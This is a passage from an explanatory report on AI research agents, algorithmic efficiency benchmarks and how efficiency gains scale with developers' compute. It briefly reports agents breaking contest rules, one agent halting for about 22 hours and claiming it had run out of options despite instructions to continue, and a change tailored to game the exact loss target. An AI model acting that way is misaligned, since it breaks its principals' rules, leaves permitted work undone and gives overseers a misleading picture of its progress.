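of the human speedup. An agent that gets from 10 minutes to 9 when people got to 8 recovers half. Across 19 such tasks, agents based on o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered less than 20% on average. They struggled even when they had pseudocode or a written description of the human improvement.

In May 2026, Intology, which makes its own research agent, published *NanoGPT-Bench*, a test of Codex, Claude Code and Autoresearch. The agents recovered 9.3% of five months of human progress. They spent most of their compute on tuning settings. Claude Code and Autoresearch considered new algorithms more often than Codex did, but rarely implemented them.

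The 9.3% and 81.7% figures are only three months apart, and better models probably explain much of the difference. GPT-5.5, which Prime Intellect was already using in May, closed only 8.1% of the gap in the August test. Agents in NanoGPT-Bench also had less time, about 2.7 days, but Fable 5 had closed 41% of its gap after one day, so the shorter time can't be the main reason.

The rules also differed: NanoGPT-Bench measures training time, while Prime Intellect counted steps and started from a simple tuned recipe. Gains in training time can come from low-level chip code, which METR (2026) found to be more common in the contest's later records. The same percentage therefore describes a different kind of gap in each test. Running Fable 5 under NanoGPT-Bench's rules would show how much the rules matter.

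Other researchers have also found that agents tune more often than they redesign. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six systems four hours to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research projects, then ran the resulting code from scratch. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 altered things like settings or the length of training but not how the model learns. The 122 that did change how the model learns scored higher, averaging 0.226 against 0.126 on a scale where 0.1 is the original algorithm and 1 is the best possible result.

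That comparison may exaggerate the value of changing the algorithm, because the submissions that changed it also tended to come from agents using more reasoning effort. When Chi and colleagues raised that effort, the share of submissions that changed the learning process rose from 8% to 64%. Also, 124 of the 290 attempts did worse than the original algorithm.

### New architectures and cleaner data

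*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi et al., 2026) combines an agent with evolutionary search. The system draws on about 150 notes from 100 papers on faster kinds of attention. In each round, it picks some of its best earlier designs, retrieves related notes, writes a new program and trains it. A second language model then condenses the results into lessons for later rounds.

The system started from DeltaNet, a human-designed model whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. Over 1,773 rounds, it trained models with about 20 million parameters and retested the promising ones at 340 million. At the larger size, 105 designs beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues then trained five of these at 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens.

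| Model at 1.3 billion parameters | Designed by | Average on the 10 benchmarks used in the search | Average on 6 new benchmarks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | People | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | People | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | People | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | ASI-Evolve | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |

The best overall design beats DeltaNet by 0.97 points, nearly three times Mamba2's margin. But its lead is 1.52 points on the benchmarks that guided the search and only 0.25 on the new ones, so the search may have partly overfitted to the benchmarks that guided it. Xu and colleagues also warn that the new designs lack optimized chip code and may not run as fast as those designed by humans.

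The system's gains from improving training data look larger. It wrote rules for cleaning Nemotron-CC, a collection of web text, tested them on samples of 500 documents and revised them. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens of the cleaned text averaged 44.13 on 18 benchmarks, up from 40.17 with the original text. Training on DCLM, the best human-made collection in the comparison, gave an average of 42.42.

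Four multiple-choice tests of general, commonsense and medical knowledge account for about 88% of the improvement. The model trained on the original text scored close to chance on all four. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, it scored 27.5%, while the model trained on the cleaned text scored 46.1%. The cleaned text may have taught the model more facts or helped it handle this style of question. On HellaSwag, which tests how well a model chooses sentence endings, the score fell from 65.3% to 62.2%.

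ASI-Evolve had a narrow goal for each task. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve one small language model in nine ways, such as making it smaller, faster to train or cheaper to run. Each candidate trained for up to 10 minutes on one chip and had to reach a fixed quality slightly below the starting model's. Each search could use up to 100 experiments.

They also included TPE, a classical method that tunes settings from a fixed list by estimating which values are likely to work. The results show what an agent gains from being able to rewrite code:

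| Target, each in a separate search | Starting program | TPE | Best agent using Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50.3 million | 26.4 million | 13.2 million |
| Training tokens needed | 399 million | 388 million | 152 million |
| Training time needed | 600 seconds | 510 seconds | 210 seconds |
| Operations per training token | 239 million | 100 million | 52 million |
| Stored memory per request when running | 33,790 KiB | 17,790 KiB | 1 KiB |

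TPE came last of the seven methods, although Chi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on the same kind of model in which it beat an agent. That experiment aimed only for the lowest loss after a short run, and careful tuning can do much to lower loss. But an agent has to change the design to cut stored memory from 33,790 KiB to 1 KiB. Some of the starting program's waste was probably easy to remove, though, because the program was built for low loss.

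Elaborate agent software often added little. A simple loop that tried one change at a time and kept what worked came second overall with both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. AutoScientists, a system of cooperating agents, ranked first with Opus 5 but did much worse with GPT-6 Astra, using only about 30 of the 100 experiments allowed per target.

### Choosing experiments better than experts

These tests mix two skills: deciding what to try and writing code that works. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated them. The model being tested, called the Researcher, described experiments in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Human experts worked through the same coding model. The eight unpublished tasks included selecting training text and fine-tuning models, and each attempt could use one H100 chip for 40 hours.

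Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each. If that expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach a final score and the model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. If the model's final score is lower than the expert's, the multiplier is the fraction of the model's compute that the expert would have needed to match it. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.07, so the expert would have needed about 7% of its compute.

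Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A run with it cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for a run by an expert, mostly in salary. The multiplier among leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The agents' final scores, measured against the expert's, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be true because scores tend to flatten late in a run, so a slightly better researcher reaches the expert's final score much sooner without ending far above it. A multiplier of 2.3 means reaching a result in less time on the same chip. It doesn't necessarily mean a lab could use fewer chips, because experiments run in parallel can't build on one another's results.

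Having a clear score helped the models. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, but it may matter for frontier research, which often has no reliable score. Models were also worse than the best experts at recognizing noise. Those experts first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored gains smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. Agents in the speedrun may have been more careful because they had to pass an eight-run test.

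### Do agents only recombine known ideas?

There is fairly strong evidence that AI research agents working alone mostly reuse known ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model with web access classify 540 of the agents' final submissions by novelty. It placed none in the top category, "invented", which requires at least one structural component absent from the literature. It also found none among roughly 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. If submissions were independent, finding none in 540 would put the true rate below about 0.6%.

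The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either. Of those submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% modified a published component. But there were only a couple of dozen, so the absence of inventions could be due to chance. If one in twenty expert submissions were normally inventive, a sample of 25 would still contain none more than a quarter of the time.

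The speedrun offers a longer history of human work, and by METR's classification people mostly recombined existing ideas there too. But about a quarter of the human records introduced something new, such as Muon, while Prime Intellect saw nothing comparable in its 153 agent runs. The human records took dozens of contributors nearly two years, whereas the longest agent run lasted nine days. The agents look less inventive than the whole community, but the evidence can't show that they are less inventive than one expert working for a week.

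Novelty is also a poor guide to value. The Transformer probably brought the largest efficiency gain of the past decade, though a strict judge might call much of it a combination of known parts. In ASI-Evolve, new ideas succeeded less often than refinements of earlier results. By Xu and colleagues' count, novel designs made up about 10% of all designs but only 6.6% of the 105 successful ones.

Agents have not shown that they can find a large improvement of the kind that makes a good paper. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI test in which agents tried to match a recent human method that they had never seen. The method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model using its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. The comparison is demanding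 because Epoch AI picked a human project that had already succeeded and left out the many that failed.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared over 90,000 AI-written research proposals, based on literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of each field but matched the concrete approaches much less well. A good idea that nobody published would count as a miss, so the comparison measures agreement with human researchers more than the quality of the ideas.

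### Contamination and scale

An agent without internet access can still draw on papers and code from its training data. This is a problem for the speedrun because contestants publish their code. Prime Intellect's models have different knowledge cutoffs, so some may have been trained on more human solutions than others. It was already well known that deeper networks beat wider ones of the same size, and this result was very likely in the training data of the model Safdar and Saadeldin used, though they list it among their agent's several independent rediscoveries.

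An idea that an agent remembers from published work can still help a developer who hadn't tried it, but it adds nothing to what the field already knows. Contamination therefore matters more when judging whether agents can speed up the whole field. TasteVal's unpublished tasks avoid most of this problem, and Opus 5.5 still beat the experts on them, so contamination can't explain all of the agents' success, at least at choosing and combining methods.

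It is less clear whether their discoveries work in larger models. Prime Intellect has no strong conviction that the methods from its speedrun would scale. In the Dublin project, the effects of three training choices reversed when the agent moved from a 5.8-million-parameter model on CIFAR-10 to a 22-million-parameter model on the harder CIFAR-100. For example, blending pairs of training images lowered accuracy by 0.68 points in the first setup but raised it by 0.77 in the second. The agent carried over its old settings and retested them only after people told it to.

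Other results have held up over modest increases in training time or model size. Chen and colleagues gave a new search the discoveries from their 10-minute experiments and trained the resulting model for an hour. Its training loss was 2.544, compared with 2.617 for the original program after the same number of operations. Because the new search could choose and modify the earlier ideas, the result shows only that some of them helped in longer training. ASI-Evolve's best architectures kept an advantage from 20 million to 1.3 billion parameters, although the advantage was small on new benchmarks.

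ASI-Evolve's largest training run was for the data experiment and used about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of what the largest language models used in early 2024. OpenRSI, an open research project, is preparing larger tests for agents. One would allow agents 18,432 H100-hours per run to work on models with 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters.

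## What do people and machines find when they work together?

Even when agents work alone, people choose the goal and write the test that scores the results. In human-in-the-loop research, people may also supply ideas, intervene while the machine is running, and decide which results to adopt.

The best-documented discoveries that people and AI have made together are small, often gains of 1% or 2% each. Evidence from inside the largest labs suggests that AI speeds up research by much more than this, but outsiders can't trace that speedup to particular discoveries.

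### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, is an evolutionary search in which language models make the changes. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AlphaEvolve*. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores each new version. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It picks earlier programs from a database that keeps a variety of designs as well as the top scorers.
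2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, along with any background the person has provided.
3. A Gemini model proposes edits to the code.
4. The system runs the edited program, starting with easy tests so that it can drop bad versions early.
5. It stores the new program and its scores for later rounds.

The search that produced Primer changed programs at random, and most random changes break a program. AlphaEvolve uses a language model, which mostly writes plausible code, so it can work on longer programs and waste fewer tests.

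In one task, engineers used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel, a piece of low-level chip code, that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel splits each matrix into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrix and the chip. The engineers collected shapes from real use, gave AlphaEvolve half of them to optimize for measured running time, and kept the other half to check the result. AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing tile sizes made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule experts had written, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The kernel therefore took up only about 5% of training time. The search took days, while engineers had previously spent months on this kind of tuning.

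AlphaEvolve also improved how Google assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are free, those processors sit idle. Engineers built a simulator from past workloads, and AlphaEvolve searched for a formula to rank the machines that could take a job. It found

score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c),

where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. A job that would use 20% of each scores −2.4. On a machine where it would use 40% of the free processor capacity and 10% of the free memory, it scores −4.75, so the first machine gets the job. The last two terms are smallest when c and m are equal, so the formula favours machines where the job uses up both resources evenly. Google put it into use, and it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide.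 Google preferred it to a neural network trained for the same purpose partly because engineers can read and debug a short formula.

In a third case, AlphaEvolve made a FlashAttention kernel 32% faster for a model that Google was running on GPUs. Human experts checked that the new code still gave correct answers.

Like FlashAttention, none of these is an algorithmic efficiency gain in the strict sense, because the number of operations stays the same. They are also small compared with the field's overall progress. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, the field gains another 1% about every three days. But 1% of a frontier training run is a lot of computing, and the result took a few days of automated work.

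AlphaEvolve has also found a new way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, using 48 multiplications. The best earlier method that also extends to larger matrices dates from 1969 and needs 49.

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, including the evolutionary search and the background information in the prompt, to see which mattered. Each removal made the results worse on two mathematical problems. They had no comparable way to measure the contribution of the engineers who picked the problems and wrote the tests.

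### Ten thousand runs with human ideas

Human ideas mattered more in the experiment described in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). For two weeks in May, the company ran two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, on the speedrun track that counts training steps. The agents could change the optimizer, the training schedules, the starting weights and related settings, but not the model or the data. They could also read other contestants' public submissions.

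The agents made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 H200-hours. Claude Code's best recipe needed 2,930 steps, about 2% fewer than the 2,990 needed by the best human recipe at the time.

| Stage | Claude Code's best | Codex's best |
|---|---|---|
| First search, working separately | 3,100 steps | 3,296 steps |
| After the agents swapped notes | Not listed | 3,205 steps |
| New ideas only | No improvement | No improvement |
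| Second search, with cleaner instructions and earlier notes | 3,040 steps | 3,037 steps |
| Third search, after people had taken the lead | 2,930 steps | 2,950 steps |

Both final recipes used Contra-Muon, a variant of the Muon optimizer that a human contestant had published. Claude Code found this variant only because it had stopped working and looked at the latest submissions when people restarted it. Neither agent reliably checked for new submissions during a run.

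Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, or once per 100 training runs, mostly to check what an agent was doing. The more important interventions came when an agent broke the contest's rules or got stuck on one method. Early on, the staff also had to explain that the aim was to keep beating each new record, not just to get below 3,500 steps. Claude Code repeatedly stopped to wait for instructions, reporting that it had run out of options. It was idle for about 22 hours in the first search, although its written instructions were to carry on.

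Advice from Keller Jordan, who created the contest, also helped. Early on, he reminded the team to measure noise and to try removing parts of a recipe. The agents rarely tried removing parts unprompted. An especially thorough round of removals and retuning cut about 20 steps from Claude Code's final recipe, which accounted for a third of its lead over the human record.

In the "new ideas only" stage, every proposal had to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. This stage came closest to removing human ideas from the experiment, and the result suggests that the agents depended heavily on them. But human contestants also relied heavily on published methods and would have struggled under the same rule. The agents may also have dropped good ideas. They didn't always retune the learning rate first when they tried a new optimizer, and Prime Intellect doubts that they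 were right to abandon every direction they did.

Human contestants overtook the agents and were well ahead by August. But in Prime Intellect's test that month, the best agent closed most of the gap to the human record without internet access. Newer models seem to need fewer human ideas during a run, though they learned many published methods in training.

### Shared credit in the speedrun

Four records on the main speedrun track credit an AI agent alongside a person. All four involved specialized systems that companies had built for this kind of research.

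| Record | Agent and developer | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge, from Hiverge AI | Communication between chips, and the control of connections that skip layers |
| 60 | Locus, from Intology | Several steps of the loss calculation merged into one kernel |
| 69 | Aster, from Aster Lab | A kernel's use of memory |
| 72 | Station, from Dualverse AI | A higher minimum learning rate, and shorter texts early in training |

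The researcher who classified the speedrun's records rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate, and as imported or adapted rather than invented. Four human records picked at random from the same months might well have received the same ratings, so this is weak evidence that agents have shallower ideas. The developers did not disclose how much compute the agents used or how many attempts failed. They also did not disclose how closely people directed the work, so the person on a "jointly credited" record may have only started the agent or may have chosen every experiment.

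Station's work also shows that a rating for depth does not always reflect how useful a contribution is. Station found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that human contestants had overlooked for months.

People also decide what enters the shared code, and this can affect the size of a gain. In a separate test, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 worked alone on a record from March 2026 and made training about 1.5% and 1% faster, respectively. The contest's maintainer reviewed their changes and judged about 70% worth merging, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. This saved time in the contest but would be little use elsewhere, because it was tailored to that exact target.

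### OpenAI's account of its own research

Inside a large lab, agents do a wider range of work, much of which has no single score to improve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers the company's whole research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. For agents, a workday is eight hours of running time, so one agent running around the clock counts as three workdays each day.

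People still set priorities, chose which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up or release a system. The agents mostly wrote code, monitored training runs and gave technical help, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of the text they produced. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

Agents also often needed steering. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out unclear cases. Over six months, more than half of the successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

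OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) followed in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose sharply between March and October:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better models are only one possible reason for the higher success rate. The mix of tasks also changed, and researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate. If they stopped delegating tasks that agents usually fail, the success rate would rise even with the same model. But if they gave better agents harder work, the figures would understate how much the agents improved.

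Success also varied a lot by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). AlphaEvolve did well on similar low-level code, but it could try many versions and time each one exactly, and engineers had chosen problems that suited it.

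The median researcher's AI use grew from more than $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agent running time reached 5.7 workdays per researcher. The heaviest users used as much as $23,000 of AI a day, according to Udinmwen.

In interviews, researchers expressed mixed views. They complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights about pre-training for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

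OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. If a team's output were proportional to its size, the remaining 60% would need to be about 1.7 times as productive to make up for the loss. But a team that loses 40% of its people probably loses less than 40% of its output, especially if it keeps all its chips, so the implied benefit is smaller. The answers are also opinions about a hypothetical trade.

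### More activity, but how much more progress?

These figures don't measure efficiency gains. An agent can spend all night testing a bad idea, and Prime Intellect's 10,000 training runs ended in a 2% lead. OpenAI's number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company notes that it also had much more compute than in 2025, so agents were not the only possible cause.

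Speeding up one part of research also leaves the other parts as bottlenecks. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five spent writing code and five spent waiting for experiments and deciding what to do next. If agents make the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes five and a half weeks, so research goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the speed. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time, and compute may become a tighter limit.

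People can badly misjudge their own speed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomly allowed or banned AI tools on 246 real coding tasks. The 16 developers took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools are far better now, so the slowdown is out of date, but the developers' misjudgment is still a reason to be careful with surveys.

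METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a more recent pilot study, compared two AI models. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly gave each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Random assignment makes it reasonable to credit the difference to the model. But everyone worked with AI, so the study doesn't measure how much faster people work with Fable 5 than without AI, or how well the model would have done alone.

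The broadest measure is how fast a lab's models improve. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying internal test results and records of compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. On the simplest reading, AI assistance alone would have raised the rate of improvement to about 1.7 times the historical rate.

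That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). There was no control group. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Scores on well-defined tasks can also rise for reasons other than algorithmic efficiency, such as more post-training compute. Still, the estimate is better evidence of faster progress than counts of code or agent hours, because it measures results.

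### Who gets the credit?

Suppose that in one week a researcher working alone could make training 1.1 times as efficient, and an agent alone could make it 1.2 times as efficient. Together they reach 1.5 times, which is more than the 1.32 times we get by multiplying their separate gains. On a logarithmic scale, the researcher's share of the joint gain is 24% if we count what the researcher achieves alone and credit the agent with the rest. If we instead count what the agent achieves alone and credit the researcher with the rest, the researcher's share is 55%. Averaging the two gives 39%, but this is a convention for dividing the extra gain from working together and doesn't establish who produced it.

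Credit is harder to divide when neither the person nor the machine can produce the gain alone. AlphaEvolve can't search for better code without a scoring function, which can't improve code by itself. The whole gain disappears without either one, so 100% of it could be credited to each. An equal split doesn't account for how hard each would be to replace. Many engineers can write a timing test for a kernel, but spotting that a data-centre scheduling problem can be reduced to one short formula may take rare expertise.

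How much credit AlphaEvolve deserves for the faster kernel also depends on how long engineers would have had to do the same work. Google's engineers could probably have found better tile sizes by hand in several months. AlphaEvolve therefore deserves most of the credit if they had only a week, but over a year its main contribution may be that the improvement came sooner and freed engineers for other work.

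People whose earlier work a project builds on can also deserve credit. The Contra-Muon contestant never worked with Prime Intellect's agents but supplied an important part of their record, and the models had learned from thousands of other researchers' papers and code. Similarly, a program chose EfficientNet's design from building blocks that people had invented.

For these reasons, a single percentage for "AI's share" of algorithmic progress wouldn't mean much. Asking what happens when people give up a particular job is more useful. The evidence is strongest for choosing experiments. In May, Prime Intellect's agents relied on human submissions, but by the autumn, on TasteVal's tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 could choose experiments more efficiently than the best expert. There is much less evidence on choosing goals, writing tests and deciding what to adopt, because people have kept those jobs in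 nearly every project. METR's fixed task would be a good start for measuring the value of working together, if some participants worked without AI and some agents worked without people.

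## Does the same improvement help a large developer more than a small one?

Once an efficiency gain such as a better optimizer is public, a graduate student with one graphics card and a company with a hundred thousand chips can both use it, but they may not benefit equally. Even if they do, whether the company keeps its lead depends on what the two are competing over.

### Access and performance

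Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less money, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys a better model. Better chips make training cheaper, as do better algorithms, so they write performance as f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money invested, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance.

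Developers can be divided into three groups. Large compute investors try to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as small AI companies, spend significant sums but don't try to lead. Compute-limited actors include individuals and academic researchers.

Suppose three developers have $100 million, $1 million and $10,000 to spend on a training run. Training a model with some "Capability X" would cost $1 billion today, and each step of progress cuts that cost a hundredfold.

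| Step | Cost of Capability X | Who can afford it | What the large investor's model would have cost at step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | Nobody | $100 million |
| 1 | $10 million | Large investor | $10 billion |
| 2 | $100,000 | Large investor and secondary actor | $1 trillion |
| 3 | $1,000 | All three | $100 trillion |

By step 3, all three actors can train a model with Capability X. But the large investor could do so two steps before the individual, and it still trains with 100 times as much compute as the secondary actor. Any capability that needs more compute will reach the three in the same order.

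The large investor therefore has a temporary monopoly on each new capability, and smaller companies have a reason to specialize. Pilz and colleagues give the example of small models for finance or role-playing that beat GPT-4 in their own niche. The large investor's advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can barely improve them.

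This simple version assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone gets every improvement, and that developers use only models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions, and note that the largest investors have raised their spending much faster than others have. The example above also assumes that progress multiplies every budget by the same factor, which isn't true of every improvement.

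### When the gain grows with the budget

When an old method's reducible loss (the part that training can remove) is a·C^(−p) and a new method's is b·C^(−q), the compute-equivalent gain is

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) · C^(1 − p/q),

which grows with C if q is larger than p.

This formula tells developers how much they save if they are content with the old method's performance. But a developer with a budget B usually spends all of it and gets a better model. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the compute the old method would need to match that better model gives an effective-compute gain of

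(a/b)^(1/p) · B^(q/p − 1).

The current version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a = 39.7 and p = 0.067 for the LSTM, and b = 86.2 and q = 0.093 for the modern Transformer. With these values, the saving grows as C^0.28 and the gain in effective compute grows as B^0.39.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Saving at the LSTM's performance | Gain in effective compute if the developer spends the whole budget |
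|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7-fold | 15-fold |
| 10²⁰ | 94-fold | 540-fold |
| 10²³ | 640-fold | 7,900-fold |
| 10²⁶ | 4,400-fold | 116,000-fold |

Switching greatly benefits both a small lab with 10²³ FLOP and an incumbent with 10²⁶, but it increases the incumbent's lead in effective compute from 1,000-fold to about 14,600-fold. These numbers are extrapolations that illustrate how much a difference in slope can matter. The LSTM runs used to fit the lines were below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the last row extends the lines by nine orders of magnitude.

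*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that larger developers have gained more from algorithmic progress than smaller ones. Counting all the innovations it covers, the study estimates that a developer training with 10¹⁶ FLOP may have gained only about 20-fold from a decade of better algorithms. At the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the estimated gain was 3,360-fold, though this figure fits the study's formulas only as a gain in effective compute. Moore's law would give about 32-fold in ten years, so at the smallest scale algorithms may have improved more slowly than chips.

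The Chinchilla correction also favoured large developers. By the study's formula, its compute saving rises from about 7-fold at 10²³ FLOP to about 130-fold at 10²⁶ FLOP. The 130-fold figure is hypothetical, because a company wasting that much compute would probably have noticed sooner.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them. In this case, a developer with T units of compute can never exceed a capability of T², however good the algorithms become. A developer with ten times as much compute has a ceiling a hundred times as high.

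### How far apart are real competitors?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes a price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. At that price, a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP costs about ten cents, so the contrast between 20-fold and 3,360-fold is not one between small labs and incumbents.

Well-funded small labs can train models at a scale comparable to that of large developers. Epoch AI estimates that the start-up Inflection used 10²⁵ FLOP for Inflection-2, and that the French company Mistral used 2.1 × 10²⁵ for Mistral Large 2. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in the same week as Mistral's model, took 3.8 × 10²⁵, less than twice as much. The gap can widen quickly, though. Epoch AI also estimates that frontier training compute has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, and that xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 24 times as much as Mistral Large 2.

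Most of the later changes to the Transformer also seem to help large and small developers about equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds a slope of 0.089 for the early-style Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. If the difference is real, the gain in effective compute grows with a developer's budget B only as B^0.045, so a developer with a thousand times the budget gains about 1.4 times as much.

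Mixture of experts is an important exception. The study treats it as a constant 2-fold gain, but Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, and found in *Towards Greater Leverage* that the gain grows with compute. Their fitted formula implies that if a model uses about 3% of its experts for each token, every tenfold increase in compute raises the gain by roughly a quarter.

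To check the formula, they trained a model with 17.5 billion parameters that uses only 0.85 billion for each token. It matched an ordinary 6.1-billion-parameter model trained on the same trillion tokens, using less than a seventh of the compute. This supports the predicted gain at one scale, but the evidence that the gain grows with compute comes from smaller runs, between about 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

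Applying these slopes to two pairs of developers shows how much more the larger one gains:

| Change | Larger developer has 24 times the compute | Larger developer has 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern Transformer | 3.4 times the gain | 15 times |
| Mixture of experts, using about 3% of experts | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| Other changes from early to modern Transformer | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |

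For a lab like Mistral, having less compute than larger developers matters far more than any extra benefit recent methods provide at larger scale. Only an improvement whose benefit grows with scale as steeply as that of the switch to Transformers would add much to the larger developers' lead.

Some gains may favour small developers. For example, Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of new optimizers over AdamW shrank as models grew. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) disputes this, reporting that the advantage holds up if researchers use good rules for carrying settings, such as the learning rate, from small models to larger ones. Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer thoroughly on models of up to about half a billion parameters but extrapolated the settings for the largest ones, so imperfect settings could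 explain some of the decline. Better data filtering may also favour small developers, since it seems to help small models more.

Reasoning training probably matters more than any of these, but the evidence on it is the thinnest. A model learns little from practice problems it almost never solves. Forethought therefore expects the gains to grow with scale, and cites work in which small models level off well below larger ones. But nobody has published a curve showing how the gain changes with compute.

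The answer also depends on the reference method. A large developer's efficiency gain over LSTMs keeps growing as it buys more chips, but its smaller rivals stopped using LSTMs years ago. If both use the same modern Transformer, this growth gives the large developer no further advantage over them. The switch to Transformers helped large developers more, but it happened once, and the gain from a future change need not grow with scale in the same way.

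Past gains may also have favoured scale because researchers were looking for methods that suited ever-larger training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers with a fixed amount of compute might instead find methods that make better and better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. This is plausible but hard to test with historical data, because compute grew throughout the period the data cover.

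### The "meek models" argument

The performance gap between two developers can shrink even as the lead in effective compute grows. In the example with 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP, switching from LSTMs to Transformers multiplies the incumbent's effective lead by almost 15, but by the same fitted lines, the gap in loss narrows from 0.42 to 0.30. Both developers are now closer to the loss that no training can remove, so there is less loss left for the incumbent's extra compute to remove.

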